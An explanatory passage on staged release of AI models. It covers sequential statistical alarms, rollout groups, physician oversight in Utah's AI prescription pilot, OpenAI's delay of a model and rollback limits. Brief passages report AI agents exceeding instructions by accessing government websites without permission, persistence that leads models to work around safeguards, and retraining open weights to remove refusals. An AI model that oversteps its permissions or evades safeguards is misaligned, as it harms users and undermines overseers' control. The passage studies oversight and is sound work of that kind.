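For example, 11 cases on the first day give L = 13.8, and 12 cases give 27.6, which is enough to stop. If the true rate is acceptable, the average value of L stays at 1 however long the test runs. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a quantity has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%.

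The drawback is a slower response to real problems. The table compares this test with an ordinary one, which signals a problem whenever the count would be significant at the 5% level if the team looked only on that day.

| Day | Cases needed, ordinary test | Cases needed, sequential test | Chance of detecting a doubled rate by then, ordinary | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 54% | 30% |
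| 2 | 16 | 19 | 86% | 64% |
| 3 | 23 | 26 | 94% | 82% |

On average, the sequential test takes about 2.4 days to detect the doubling, compared with 1.7 days for the ordinary test. At ten cases a day, the delay means about seven more cases.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold of 20 is only a convention. A better one depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability, before the rollout, that the new version has the unacceptable rate. If the team must decide now, it should stop when

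L > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed harm) × (1 − q) / q

With q = 10%, the last factor is 9. A threshold of 20 then makes sense only if a false alarm is about 2.2 times as bad as a missed doubling, which is hard to defend for any serious harm. If missing the harm is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 3. Nine cases on the first day would be enough to reach it, and the chance of detecting a doubled rate that day would rise from 30% to 67%. However, the team would have to accept up to a one in three chance of a false alarm.

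Since the team can usually wait another day, it can also use two thresholds. At L = 3 it stops adding users, which does little harm, and at L = 20 it returns everyone to the old version. If 20 measures shared a combined 5% limit, the threshold for each would have to rise to 400, which would delay every alarm. It is better to have strict rules for a few serious behaviours and treat alarms on the rest as reasons to read some conversations. Some harms are serious enough that one confirmed case, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, is reason to stop without any statistics.

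### Random shares and trusted groups

A developer can release the new version to a growing random share of users or to one chosen group after another. With random shares, the users at 1% resemble those at 10% and at 100%, so each stage adds evidence about the same population. With chosen groups, a good result in one group may provide little evidence about how the next will respond.

| Group with access | What remains untested |
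|---|---|
| Staff | Use by people who don't know the product's weaknesses |
| Invited organisations | Most personal conversations, and attacks by outsiders |
| Paying subscribers | People on the free plan, who may get a different model |
| One country | Other languages, and local subjects such as another country's law |

Trusted groups are still the better choice when the main danger is misuse. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes officials' worries about spies, criminals and rogue insiders gaining access to highly capable models. A test on a random 1% of accounts will include some attackers. Someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one into the test, and needs only one to find a weakness and publish it.

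The two methods can also be combined. A developer can limit a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in other people's software, to organisations it has checked, and release the rest of the model to a growing random share of all users. When it admits a new group, it can start with a random tenth of its members.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a trial in Utah in which AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. The company's agreement with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), runs for 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's approved proposal. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after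 they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, instead says the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end near the 600th.

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the AI's error rate at 3%, so it could still make up to 300 errors among 10,000 later patients. If they found none in the first 500, the bound would be 0.6%, or up to 60 errors among 10,000 later patients. Those rates may be tolerable for acne cream, but not for a drug that can stop the heart.

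The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter procedure than the press reports do. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Before Nolla can apply to move to later review, physicians must have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and the AI must have missed no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that rule out an AI prescription.

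An AI that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run would still have a 29% chance of scoring 95% or better on 100 patients, but only about a 4% chance on 500. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases, so it may pass easily. But Doctronic's earlier pilot, in which an AI renewed prescriptions in Utah, is a reason for caution. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives a figure of over 99% agreement from before that pilot began. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the pilot's first five months. The sample was small and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing,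 but the lower one comes from the work the AI was going to do.

The rule about hard stops is weaker than it sounds because most patients don't have one. If ten of 500 applicants have one and the AI catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of patients with hard stops in wider use. Volunteers with mild acne won't provide enough of these cases, so the test also needs invented patients. The state has independent auditors stress-test the safeguards.

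Utah has already corrected a similar problem in its pilot with Doctronic. The pilot could originally move to less supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, even if a rarely prescribed drug accounted for almost none of them. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own.

Agreement between physicians and the AI also can't show whether patients get better. Acne treatments usually take weeks to work, so if 100 people sign up quickly, physicians could approve all their prescriptions before anyone knows whether the treatments worked. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients could provide this evidence, but the state would have to wait for it before reducing supervision. Fadul hopes eventually to treat patients as young as 13, but the current trial admits only adults, so teenagers would need a new stage with full review.

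In the long term, the state's plan calls for monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, an audit of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten errors. The plan also requires Nolla to report any severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing everything.

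### OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

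In the statement Beaumont quotes, Jain did not say whether the evidence came from tests or from employees using the model. It could not have come from public use, because OpenAI had not released the model to the public. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without permission. Beaumont reports both decisions but does not identify GPT-6.1 as the model behind those incidents.

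Only internal use could have shown how often the behaviour occurred in real work, but a developer can justify a delay without knowing the rate if the behaviour is serious enough. OpenAI also didn't give a numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether it set one before seeing the results or made a judgement afterwards. Persistence is particularly hard to judge by usefulness, because it can help a model finish a task but also lead it to work around a safeguard.

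### The cost of waiting

Staged release makes some people wait for a model that would benefit them. Suppose a new version has a 5% chance of a serious fault, which the developer would find within a week whether 1% of users had it or everyone did. A one-week stage at 1% makes the other 99% wait a week for a good version but protects them from a faulty one during that week. The delay is worthwhile if the faulty version would do more than 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as much harm in a week as the good version would do good. Clumsy formatting would not meet this test, but dangerous medical advice easily could. Developers can therefore release minor changes quickly and save long stages for changes that could do serious damage.

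Choosing who gets access first can also give insiders an advantage. A software company among the first customers for GPT-5.6, for example, could use the model before its competitors. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI objected to government control of early access becoming "the long-term default".

Choosing users at random mostly removes this objection, since nobody can lobby for a place. It doesn't when the danger is misuse, because the stage is then meant to give defenders a head start. The developer can still include small organisations, publish the conditions for joining and set a date for reviewing the restriction. The wait for GPT-5.6 was about two weeks, which is a modest delay but also gave defenders little time to find and repair flaws in their software.

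The final version also differed slightly from the original plan. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI made "many changes" after discussions with the government. If a developer changes a model during a stage, it should restart the count for any behaviour the changes could affect. Otherwise, its 157,000 conversations may come from a version that it will not release.

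Developers can sometimes supervise a system instead of excluding people from the early stages of its release. Physicians check every prescription for Nolla's first patients, but the patients still get their treatment without an office visit, so they receive much of the benefit at lower risk. This works as long as there are enough physicians, but nobody could check every reply from a chatbot with millions of users before it is sent.

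### What rollback can and cannot undo

Rollback means returning users to the old version. The developer must have kept that version, have enough servers to run it for everyone, and be able to switch users back without an app update. A holdback group helps because it keeps the old version running, though for far fewer people. The old version must also be able to read data the new version has saved, such as memories, summaries and half-finished projects. Teams should rehearse the rollback before launch and name someone who can order it at any hour without calling a meeting.

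A fast rollback matters because harm continues until it is complete. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and the team needs two days to notice it and one day to reverse the release, about as long as the GPT-4o rollback took. With five million conversations a day, three days at full release would produce 1,500 cases, compared with 15 at a 1% stage. Sometimes the team can act faster by turning off one tool or adding a filter while it prepares the full rollback, but it should test the modified system too.

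Rollback doesn't reverse what has already happened. It can't make a leaked password secret again or unsend an agent's email, and a person who has acted on bad advice may not be able to undo the result. If users have found a way to make the model help with an attack, the same method may work on other models. Utah's regulators apply this reasoning when they choose what to test. They are less willing to allow a trial when a wrong answer could cause more serious harm that is harder to undo.

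Withdrawing a model can also do harm. Business customers may have built products around it, and some people will have become attached to it. A few weeks' notice and continued access to old conversations would make the change easier for them, but an urgent safety problem may leave no time for either.

A developer can't roll back a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can keep a copy. When OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. A developer can first offer such a model on its own servers, where it can still limit access and withdraw the model. Testers would have to use the model without the developer's filters to learn what the published version could do, since people who download the weights can leave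 those filters out. They should also try retraining the model to remove its refusals, as some of those people will.
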